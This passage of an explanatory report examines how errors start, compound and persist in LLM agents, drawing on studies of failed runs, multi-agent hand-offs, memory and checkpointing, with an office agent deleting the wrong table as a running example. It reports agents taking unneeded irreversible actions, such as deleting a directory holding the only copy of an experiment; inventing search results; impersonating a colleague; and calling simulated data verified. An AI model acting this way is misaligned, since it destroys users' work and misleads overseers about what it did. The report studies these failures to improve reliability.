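Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not produce the same resistance to errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the reasoning models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason is that earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so the models approached each turn afresh.

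Leading agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this form is mostly a problem of the past. But the experiment that showed this immunity covered only one family of models, and its task let a model recalculate the total from the words still in its context. More reasoning can't restore rows that an agent has deleted by mistake.

A mistake can also persist without making the model any more error-prone. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, process a ledger and number each record as it went. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later, though it added correctly each time. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned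 to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval's model was small, but any agent whose only source for a value is its own notes could pass on an error in the same way.

Failed attempts left in the context can also make later ones more likely to fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis by Yang of results from a coding benchmark. Yang estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times as high when the failed attempt was still in the context as when the agent started with a clean context. Treating retries as independent overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

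### What happens after a first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for these patterns in more realistic work. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer's terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 2,620, which doesn't match its own breakdown.) The agents used models from several families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

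Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs by type.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. When there was no visible sign of failure, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

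The 30.5% is not directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' finding that agents fix about half of their errors. Duan and colleagues counted small slips, such as typing in the wrong field, and checked only whether the agent corrected them. Rahman and colleagues counted decisions that took the agent off course and checked whether it finished the whole task.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but about two thirds of them resulted from an earlier mistake. First mistakes were most often errors of reasoning or planning. Someone who reads only the error messages in a log will therefore mostly see the consequences of earlier mistakes.

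Results also differed sharply between the two main kinds of work:

| | Software repairs | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Rahman and colleagues found that after a wrong step, the next one was about 14 times as likely to be wrong in software repairs and 11 times as likely in terminal tasks. Self-conditioning could be part of the reason, but a wrong step can also leave a file broken and cause the next step to fail, and some tasks are hard from start to finish. The researchers observed errors as they occurred and did not introduce any, so their figures can't separate these causes.

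They attribute the difference in solved tasks to feedback. On software repairs, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test often revealed it and a passing test confirmed the fix. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

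If feedback is the main cause, generality makes early mistakes more dangerous. A general-purpose agent does all kinds of work, and most office work has no test suite to catch mistakes. If the office agent deletes the wrong customers' records, for example, the database will still confirm the deletion.

About 43% of the failed runs, however, had no single first mistake, and the work went wrong gradually.

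In 84.1% of the failed runs on software and terminal tasks, the last step looked correct when judged alone. An audit of all the runs also found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that the benchmark had scored as solved. None of these actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the disk filled up and the agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost.

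Such actions occurred in at most 2.6% of runs, and the AI judges disagreed about them more than about most other questions. But the run with the lost experiment still counts as a success when the success rate is calculated.

### A two-state example

The figures for terminal tasks are close to a simple case in which errors follow 5% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones. Let w be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. A wrong step follows either a correct step or another wrong one, so

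w = 0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w.

This gives 0.45w = 0.05, so w = 1/9. A burst of errors continues at each step with probability 0.60, so bursts last 1/(1 − 0.60) = 2.5 steps on average.

At the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer runs contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Starting from a correct step, the agent has a 60% chance of getting through the next ten without an error (0.95¹⁰). If errors were independent and one step in nine were wrong, that chance would be 31%. A user who tries the agent on a few short tasks will therefore see more error-free runs than its average error rate suggests.

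Helping an agent end a run of errors sooner can reduce its share of wrong steps nearly as much as making such runs less frequent. Halving the 5% chance of an error after a correct step reduces the share from 11.1% to 5.9%. Halving the 60% chance of an error after a wrong step reduces it to 6.7%.

The example leaves out lasting damage, because the agent recovers fully after one correct step. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the share of mistakes that were fresh, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. A two-state process would settle into a steady mix within a few steps, so real mistakes must have longer-lasting effects. The office agent's choice of "customers_old" is one such mistake, because every later step depends on it.

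### Errors that pass between agents

In many systems, one agent plans a task and others search, write code or check the result. A second agent might catch the first one's mistake or accept it as fact.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six such systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and showed up after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the agents reused the wrong information a median of five times (range two to eight) before the failure appeared. That count includes reuse by the same agent as well as hand-offs between agents. Commonly, one agent formed a false belief and sent it in a message to another, which acted on it.

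In a fifth of the runs of one system, CaptainAgent, the managing agent passed on a garbled or different task at the first hand-off, so the specialists worked on a question the user hadn't asked. In about a quarter of all the runs, the error began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done. These inventions usually reached the final answer within about five steps. When an agent had misread a real result, the error took a median of 8.5 steps to appear.

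In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so they soon got stuck in the same way.

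In one run at a simulated software company, a user asked an agent to get the address of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and began waiting for Alex to reply. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting.

These results cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a second agent catches a mistake in time for the run to succeed. A language model did all the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have not yet measured how well its labels match people's. In 59% of the runs that had human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the decisive mistake people had marked. The two points can differ without either being wrong, because an error may enter a plan well before an agent acts on it.

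Agents weren't always responsible for the final answer. In 26 of 58 runs of another system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter shut down the managing agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed an answer that no agent had produced.

### Do agents cling to failing choices?

People often keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If agents did the same, they would treat the work they had built on an early mistake as a reason to keep going.

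In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini in four versions of a classic investment experiment, with 6,500 trials in total. In the basic version, the model plays an executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions of a company and later divides another $20 million between them. When the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the new money. It gave the division $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the original choice. People, by contrast, tend to invest most in a failing division when they chose it themselves.

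In the second version, the model advised another executive. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division, but it supported switching to the other division only 12.6% of the time. It may therefore have been rejecting most plans after a bad result. The paper's coding of these answers is also unclear.

In the third version, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was the boss and the other an adviser, and in 99.2% when they decided together as peers.

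The paper's tables and text do not fully agree on this experiment. The counts behind the two escalation rates, 115 of 249 and 249 of 251, are consistent with the reported statistical test. But the table also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of money allocated to the consumer division, with an overall average of 0.487, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size. The escalation rates seem to be in the wrong column. The text gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each group if hierarchy made no difference, but that is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. The correct figure is about 182. The discussion also describes the model as rational in the first three experiments, although the third includes the 99.2% escalation rate.

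The rates are probably still valid despite these slips, but the comparison with a lone agent is weak because the experiments used different measures. The first measured average amounts of money, while the third classified each trial as escalation or not.

In the last version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the budget on average. However, the executive's stock options depended on the division, so the character also had a financial reason to support it.

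Later tests mostly find that models working alone show little attachment to past investment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially none in the open model gpt-oss-120B across twelve conditions, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But its prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects, which an agent in the middle of a task may not know. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also found that most models differed from people in how long they stuck with a goal.

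*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to an agent's real work by giving search agents histories with one or more failed attempts. After two failed attempts, a Qwen model became much less likely to change its strategy, while other models showed a smaller drop or none. None of these later tests has two agents decide as peers, so the 99.2% result still needs to be replicated.

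Agents can also fail to undo an old choice. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents managing a simulated investment fund. The agents first pursued a temporary goal, such as profit, then had to return to their main one, such as cutting emissions. Their instructions told them to sell the high-emission stocks at that point. The researchers scored the stocks that agents still held as "drift through inaction", and drift was stronger after a longer temporary phase. The four models tested are now old.

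There is therefore little evidence that agents escalate their commitment to a mistake the way people do. An agent that keeps using the wrong table more likely does so because the table's name is still in its context and nothing has contradicted that choice.

### Errors replayed from memory

Starting a new session clears the context, but an agent with memory may still repeat the mistake. If the office agent wrongly notes that "customers_old" is the right table for deletions, an agent that reads the note next year will start with the same error.

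Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past tasks and what they did on them. For a new task, each agent retrieves the most similar old ones and uses them as examples. The researchers found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output also closely resembles the stored output, which they call experience-following. The agent therefore copies old mistakes as readily as old successes. If it also stores the repeated mistake, it has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task.

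They compared four rules for what to store:

| What the agent added to its memory | Questions on hospital records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Storing only good runs was best for all three, but it relied on an answer key, which an office agent wouldn't have. Using an AI judge instead nearly doubled the score on hospital records but left the driving agent below its starting point. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring a bad example. Xiong and colleagues also found that outdated records do harm,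 which is a separate problem because those records may have been correct when stored.

Many agents store lessons, such as the rule "use customers_old for deletions", instead of whole runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports that deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. While the rule is in memory, it affects what the agent does, and the agent stores records of those runs. Even after the rule is deleted, the agent can learn it again from those records. The researchers call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but the links alone don't prove that one rule caused the next.

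They also compared ways of storing experience, using three models on three benchmarks. In seven of the nine combinations, agents that stored both their runs and the lessons they drew from them did worse than agents that stored only the runs. With Llama-4-Scout on a set of simulated science tasks, the success rate was 20.0% with stored runs, 7.2% with stored runs and lessons, and 9.4% with no memory of earlier tasks. A fourth design stored the runs, wrote new advice for each task when that seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards. It beat the other three memory designs in eight of the nine combinations. A bad run can still mislead such an agent, but a wrong lesson doesn't affect later tasks unless the agent draws it again.

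An agent can also learn a harmful lesson from an experience that contained no mistake. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested models with notes they had written after harmless interactions. With notes that stressed rigour, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to find flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments; without notes, no model did so in more than 4%. With notes that stressed empathy, Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one 84.0% of the time, up from 52.5%. Many of the notes turned a single occasion into a general rule, and 92% of those on rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. Storing only successful runs would not keep such notes out, because nothing went wrong in the original interactions.

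## When an agent should drop its plan, and how errors are caught and undone

An agent that has built its work on the wrong data table should drop its plan and start again. But most plans are sound, and an agent that questioned its plan after every step would take far longer to do ordinary work. Decades before language models could use tools, philosophers and computer scientists were studying how to balance sticking to a plan with reconsidering it.

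### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Thinking takes time, and the world can change while an agent thinks. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from this problem and builds on a theory of intention that Bratman, a philosopher, published in 1987. Someone who plans to attend a meeting doesn't keep weighing everything else they could do that afternoon. They work out how to get there, ignore options that would make them miss it, and make other plans assuming they will attend. The plan saves effort only if they don't keep reconsidering it.

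Their design for an artificial agent therefore includes a filter that discards options incompatible with its existing plans. A "filter override" also checks for the few problems and opportunities serious enough to justify reconsidering a plan. When the override is triggered, the agent compares the new option with the old plan, which it may still keep. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent waste time reconsidering plans it ends up keeping, while one that is not sensitive enough lets it continue with plans it would have changed if it had reconsidered them. The office agent would make this second error if it saw a log entry showing that the billing software had just used "customers_old" and continued with its plan without reconsidering it.

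The override must also take little effort. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that if it took as much effort as full deliberation, the agent might as well deliberate about everything. A quick test won't always match the result of full deliberation, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Suppose someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The person can tell from the artist's name alone that the trip is worth reconsidering, without first comparing trains and hotels.

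This rule is mainly about attractive alternatives, but the office agent needs a warning that its present plan is bad. Ease of checking matters just as much for warnings, and some are very easy to check. For instance, one query is usually enough to find the date a program last changed a table.

Persistence may have similar benefits for people. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's attachment to their chosen goals often looks irrational but can save mental effort, protect a decision from interference, and keep up motivation when rewards are far away. A software agent has no obvious need for motivation, but its computing time is limited and its context fills up with material that could distract it.

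### Degrees of commitment

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines how committed an agent is by when it can drop a goal. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. An agent with a "relativized" commitment can also drop the goal when it believes another specified condition holds. For example, the office agent could drop its goal of deleting the old records if it believed the firm's lawyer had ordered everyone to keep them.

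Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which lets them define several kinds of agent within one logic. They describe three strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible.
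- An open-minded agent keeps the intention only until it believes it has succeeded or the intention is no longer among its goals.

If the lawyer's email arrives halfway through the job, the blind agent keeps deleting. The single-minded agent does too, because deletion is still possible. The open-minded agent stops if the email changes its goals.

None of these strategies would stop the office agent from deleting records from the wrong table, because they all depend on what the agent believes. It believes that "customers_old" is out of use and that it can delete the records, and afterwards it believes that it has succeeded. Something else would have to make the agent doubt its plan, because a rule about commitment only determines how it responds once it has doubts.

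Rao and Georgeff also distinguish an action that fails from one that never happens. A thief who tries to rob a bank and fails leaves the world in a different state from a thief who stays at home. Similarly, an agent that drops its plan halfway through a deletion still has a half-empty table to deal with.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers tested these ideas in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent delivers tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes and tiles appear and disappear at a rate the researchers set, so a plan can become pointless while the agent is carrying it out.

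In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score points by reaching holes before they vanish. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents could do better, because they gave up on vanished holes and noticed new ones sooner. Longer planning times favored bold agents.

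Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also needed fuel and earned more points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. The experiment ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. Agents with stronger commitment tended to score higher. Their advantage grew as the world changed faster, peaked, and then shrank, and it was not statistically significant at either the slowest or the fastest rate.

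Pollack's explanation is that a slow world leaves plenty of time to think, so saving thinking time helps little. As the pace increases, delays do more harm and commitment helps more. In a very fast world, an agent completes only a few tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more, and both kinds of agent score badly. The most committed agents never did worse on average than the least committed, unlike in some of Kinny and Georgeff's results, possibly because the two studies implemented commitment differently and Pollack's most committed agents still sometimes reconsidered.

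A simple calculation shows how the cost of thinking and the rate of change interact. Suppose an agent checks its plan every k steps, each check costs as much as c steps of work, and in each step there is a small probability h that the plan stops being any good. Checking costs c/k per step. A plan that fails goes unnoticed for about k/2 steps on average, which wastes about hk/2 per step. The total, c/k + hk/2, is lowest when

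k = √(2c/h).

If a check takes two steps and the plan has a 1% chance of failing in each step, the agent should check every 20 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, raising that chance to 4%, the agent should check every 10 steps, which is only twice as often.

An office database changes slowly compared with an agent that makes several calls a minute, so by this reasoning the agent should mostly stick to its plan. But the calculation counts only wasted time, and in the Tileworld, too, an agent that pursues the wrong hole loses points but destroys nothing. A bad plan does more damage when the next step is a permanent deletion, so the agent should check its plan immediately before that step, even if no regular check is due.

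### Self-checking and its limits

An agent can check its own work, but Rahman and colleagues' failure study found that it rarely notices a first mistake when nothing visibly breaks. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. The agent may not know that something is wrong, or it may know but be unable to fix it.

In PIVOT, the agent writes an explicit plan, carries it out, and then compares what happened with the plan. It looks for the earliest step that the evidence doesn't support, keeps everything before that step, and rewrites the rest. It accepts the new version only if it appears better. A final check compares the result with all the user's requirements.

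The researchers ran PIVOT in two ways. In one, the agent judged for itself which requirements it had failed to meet. In the other, the benchmark's own scoring program supplied the list, without explaining how to fix anything. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were:

| Task | Ordinary agent | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, with the scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
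| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| General research questions | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

On the shopping tasks, the agent could fix almost all the requirements it had missed once it knew which they were, but it found few of them by itself. The improvement of up to about 94% reported in the paper's abstract comes from the runs with the scoring program. Without that program, the improvement on the same tasks was about 10%. The lower figure is more relevant to an office agent, which has no scoring program for "the right customers".

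When agents failed the research questions, it was mostly because they had never found the necessary evidence, so there was no unsupported step to go back to. Searching again with the same tools returned the same results.

### Feedback and evidence from outside the agent

Feedback from the environment can catch errors that self-checking can't, as failing tests did in software repairs. Much of the useful evidence is less obvious than a failed test, and agents usually ignored such evidence in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The researchers also asked which controls could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected.

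An independent judge that read the ignored evidence could have done so in 74% of the runs, and a task contract in 67%. The contract would set the goal, the conditions that must stay true, the permitted actions and the budget before the agent starts. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have covered 43% of the runs, and a rule for stopping a stalled run 40%.

Keeping a record of where each stored fact came from would have covered only 38% of runs, but it was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. In most of those 20, an agent had made something up. A rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked the made-up claim before another agent could use it.

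These percentages are only estimates of what might have worked, because a language model judged each case from the record and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The judge would probably miss some of the evidence too, given how often agents had the right evidence and did nothing with it.

Simple filters are a poor substitute for reading the record of an agent's run. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Agents took 97% of those actions without acknowledging any risk, so a filter that looks for signs of hesitation would also miss most of them.

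### How well other models find mistakes

A separate model can read a run without having produced it. To measure how well this works, Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from 1,423 of their runs and asked six models to find the first mistake in those that had failed. Three of the six did as follows:

| Judge | Software repairs | Terminal tasks | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
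| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The first two columns include the best results of any judge, and both are under a third. The biological runs were much shorter, averaging about 10 steps compared with about 30 for the others, and only 38 of them had failed. Judges often came close. For example, GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the software runs. Stronger models released since then may do better.

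Rahman and colleagues' figures for the longer tasks give little support to their conclusion that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run failed than where. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of the runs it flags that did fail. The best judge scored 88.2% on terminal tasks, but a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 85.7%, because 541 of the 721 runs had failed. On software repairs, the two scores were 69.9% and 67.5%. The gap was large only on the biological runs, where they were 80.0% and 54.3%.

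As a judge of terminal runs, GPT-5.5 caught 97.8% of the failures, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 144 of the 180 correct runs. A firm that used it would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave too few warnings on software repairs, where it missed about two thirds of the failures.

### Scout and choosing among finished runs

The researchers also trained Scout, a much smaller model with about 4 billion parameters, to do this job. They first taught it to imitate step-by-step explanations by a larger model that had the correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout for correct judgments.

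Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier that approves everything is usually right, and the reward had to discourage this. If the reward were the average of two scores, one for approving correct steps and one for catching wrong ones, approving everything would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two scores instead, so approving everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A verifier that approves 90% of the correct steps and catches 60% of the wrong ones scores 0.54. The full reward for a failed run gives this product a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for a correct verdict on the whole run, so that Scout could learn something before it was able to catch individual mistakes.

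Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the large models, and it also worked on biological data, which was not in its training data. The researchers then used it to pick the best of several finished attempts at a task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8%, which Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in a single attempt, to 90.2%. The rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data.

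The Terminal-Bench result is impressive for such a small model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. But the benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain is seven or eight tasks. Most of Scout's training runs were also terminal tasks, which probably explains why it helped less elsewhere. On software repairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt, only 1.2 points below the result with Scout.

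Picking the best of several finished attempts works when each attempt runs in its own disposable copy of the system. In a live system, every attempt has real effects, including the ones the verifier rejects. If the office agent tried the deletion five times and Scout picked the best attempt, the records deleted in the other four would still be gone.

Running more attempts on a live system can increase the harm. If each attempt had a 2.6% chance of an unsafe action, which is the failure study's upper estimate, five independent attempts would have about a 12% chance of at least one unsafe action.

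Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead interrupt a run as soon as it detects the decisive mistake, but they tested only finished runs. Interrupting a run correctly is harder because the verifier may have only two table names and a guess to work from, whereas a finished run shows all the consequences of the mistake.

### Cleaning the context

After a mistake is found, the record of it stays in the agent's context. Yang's analysis suggested that an agent is more likely to fail if it tries again with its failed attempts still there. The harness can remove the failed part, replace the whole history with a summary, or start again from the instruction alone.

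PIVOT removes only the part of a failed run that went wrong. Two of the methods it was compared with give the agent the whole failed run and ask for another attempt. On planning tasks that the methods solved, PIVOT used about a quarter as many extra tokens as either of those two. But it depends on finding the right place to cut. If the agent cuts after its first mistake, it keeps the mistake and treats it as sound work.

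Work can restart from a summary without anyone locating the mistake, but the agent that made the mistake usually writes the summary. If the office agent sums up its progress as "identified customers_old as the archive table", the new context contains the wrong belief without the evidence against it. The agents in Wang and colleagues' runs similarly carried false beliefs into new plans.

A clean start removes the mistaken belief but also erases useful knowledge. The agent no longer knows which approaches failed, so it may try them again. Worse, it may not know what it has already done. An agent that loses its history after emailing half the customers could start over and email those customers again.

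A better summary would separate what happened from what the agent concluded. The harness can copy the user's instruction word for word, list every action that changed something, and keep important tool results along with their sources. It can leave out the agent's conclusions, because the agent can draw them again. Recording where each fact came from helps tell the two apart, since a conclusion like "customers_old is out of use" has no source, unlike "The tool listed two tables."

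Cleaning the context changes the model's input but doesn't undo the agent's actions. If the agent has already deleted half the rows in a table, they stay deleted, and with a fresh context the agent may mistake the remaining rows for the complete table.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. An agent needs checkpoints of both its own state, including its context and memory, and the state of the systems it has changed. Restoring only one makes the two inconsistent. If an administrator restores deleted data in a database but leaves the agent's context alone, the context still contains a record that the deletion succeeded. If the harness restores the context but not the outside systems, the agent may repeat actions it has already taken.

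Wang and colleagues, citing two 2026 papers, *Safe to Resume?* and *ACRFence*, report that a restored agent can repeat payments that have already gone through. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But an agent writes each request anew. If the key comes from the text of the request, "refund order 1182" and "return payment for order 1182" get different keys, and the customer gets two refunds. The harness could build the key from the order number instead, but this would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

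Returning to an earlier state helps only if the agent then does something different. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have run into it again. A checkpoint also can't detect an error. When the annotating model listed controls that would have both detected and reached the error, it included checkpoints for only one run.

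Checkpoints also have to go back far enough. In a 100-step run that followed the typical pattern in Wang and colleagues' study, the error would enter at step 18 and appear at step 85, so a harness that kept only the last 20 steps would have no checkpoint from before the error. Since judges often miss the exact step by a few, it makes sense to go back somewhat further than the step they identify. The agent then has to repeat a few steps, but going back too little leaves the mistake in place.

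### Staged changes and compensating actions

Discarding a change before it takes effect is easier than reversing it afterwards. Many databases support transactions, which group changes so that the database makes either all of them permanent or none. The office agent could run its deletion inside a transaction, check which accounts would disappear, and make the deletion permanent only if the result looks right.

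A transaction normally covers a single database, and leaving one open until the manager returns from lunch can lock other people out of the records. For waits this long, the agent can mark records as "pending deletion" and let a scheduled program remove them later. Programmers similarly make changes on a separate branch, and some email programs hold each message briefly before sending it.

Staging delays the job, which isn't finished until the change takes effect. The manager wants to get rid of records that the firm should no longer hold, and marked records are still there. If the audit is on Thursday, a thirty-day waiting period would leave them there during the audit. A two-day period might end in time, but it gives people less time to discover a mistake.

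Backups help after a permanent deletion, but restoring the whole database from Tuesday's backup would also erase every order placed on Wednesday. An administrator instead has to copy back only the missing records and resolve any conflicts, for instance if a deleted customer has since opened a new account.

Some effects can't be reversed, and the agent can only take a compensating action, which makes up for some of the harm. For example, it can send a correction after a mistaken email or refund a double charge. Neither restores the earlier state, since the recipient has already read the email and the customer was short of money for a week. A compensating action can also go wrong, especially if the agent still relies on the assumption that caused the original mistake.

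An agent should therefore identify a compensating action before it does something irreversible. If there is no good one, the irreversible step needs a person's approval. The agent can also leave irreversible steps until the end of a job, after the steps most likely to reveal a mistake.

Wang and colleagues' study offers little evidence on how well any of this works, because in 92 of its 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The failed agents were mostly answering questions or programming in test environments, where the worst result was a wrong answer. A restore might fix a quite different proportion of errors for agents that send emails and move money.

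### The wrong table, step by step

The office agent makes its first mistake at step two, when it lists the tables and picks "customers_old" because of the name. Catching the mistake then would save the most work, because the agent could switch tables with nothing to undo. A rule that every claim needs a source would flag the agent's assumption that the table is out of use, and a query for the table's latest changes would show that the billing software had written to it that morning.

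If the agent doesn't check, it searches for accounts that closed more than seven years ago and gets a believable number of rows. Checking its own work probably won't help, because the search is correct for the table it chose. A separate verifier that reads only the run would have the same problem. The verifier would need evidence the agent hadn't looked at, such as recent payments, since an account that closed seven years ago should not have paid an invoice last month. A task contract could make this check automatic by forbidding the deletion of any account with a payment in the past year.

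The same check can run when the agent stages the deletion. If the agent uses a transaction, the check fails and the database discards the change. If the agent only marks the records and the billing software skips marked accounts, the accounts department may notice the missing invoices the next morning. Removing the marks would still fix the problem at that point.

If the agent deletes the records permanently, the database confirms the deletion and the agent tells the manager that the job is done. Probably no one notices the mistake until invoices go missing. The administrator then has to copy thousands of records from a backup without overwriting newer orders, the invoices go out late, and the manager needs a second email to correct the first.

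Restoring the agent's context to the moment before step two wouldn't help by itself, because the agent would have to choose between the same two names and would probably make the same guess. It also needs to know that the billing software uses the table. If the agent saved a note that "customers_old" is the right table for deletions, someone has to correct the note too, or the agent may delete the restored records before the next audit.

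## How an agent's knowledge goes out of date

The office agent's note naming "customers_old" as the right table for deletions was wrong from the start. An agent can do just as much damage with information that was correct when the agent received it. Tuesday's list of 412 accounts was out of date by Wednesday because a former customer had placed an order overnight.

An agent keeps information in its model's weights, its context and its memory, and each goes out of date differently. The weights, which are numbers set during training, hold general knowledge such as how to write a database query. They stay the same until the developer retrains the model, so they become more out of date every day. The context holds tool results, which can be out of date within seconds. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions, which may be months old and undated.

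A general-purpose agent has to decide when to read something and whether to read it again, whereas the refund form always looks up the order at the moment of payment. The agent also draws on many more sources that others can change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the examples of database records, the status of software issues and shared documents, all of which people, programs or other agents can edit while the agent works.

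If each fact an agent has read has a 1% chance of changing before the agent uses it, and the changes are independent, a task that depends on one fact has a 1% chance of relying on something outdated, and a task that depends on 30 has a 26% chance. The 1% is invented, and real rates vary widely. A price list may stay the same for a year, while an inbox may change within a minute. The argument that generality makes this problem worse rests on reasoning, because none of the experiments below compares general agents with narrow ones.

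### Knowledge fixed at training

A model's training cutoff is the date of the most recent text in its training data. Anything later has to reach the model through its context.

Much of the training data is far older than the cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year appeared in phrases like "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. The data ran up to 2023, but the most common year was 2008 in one stage of training and 2010 in the other.

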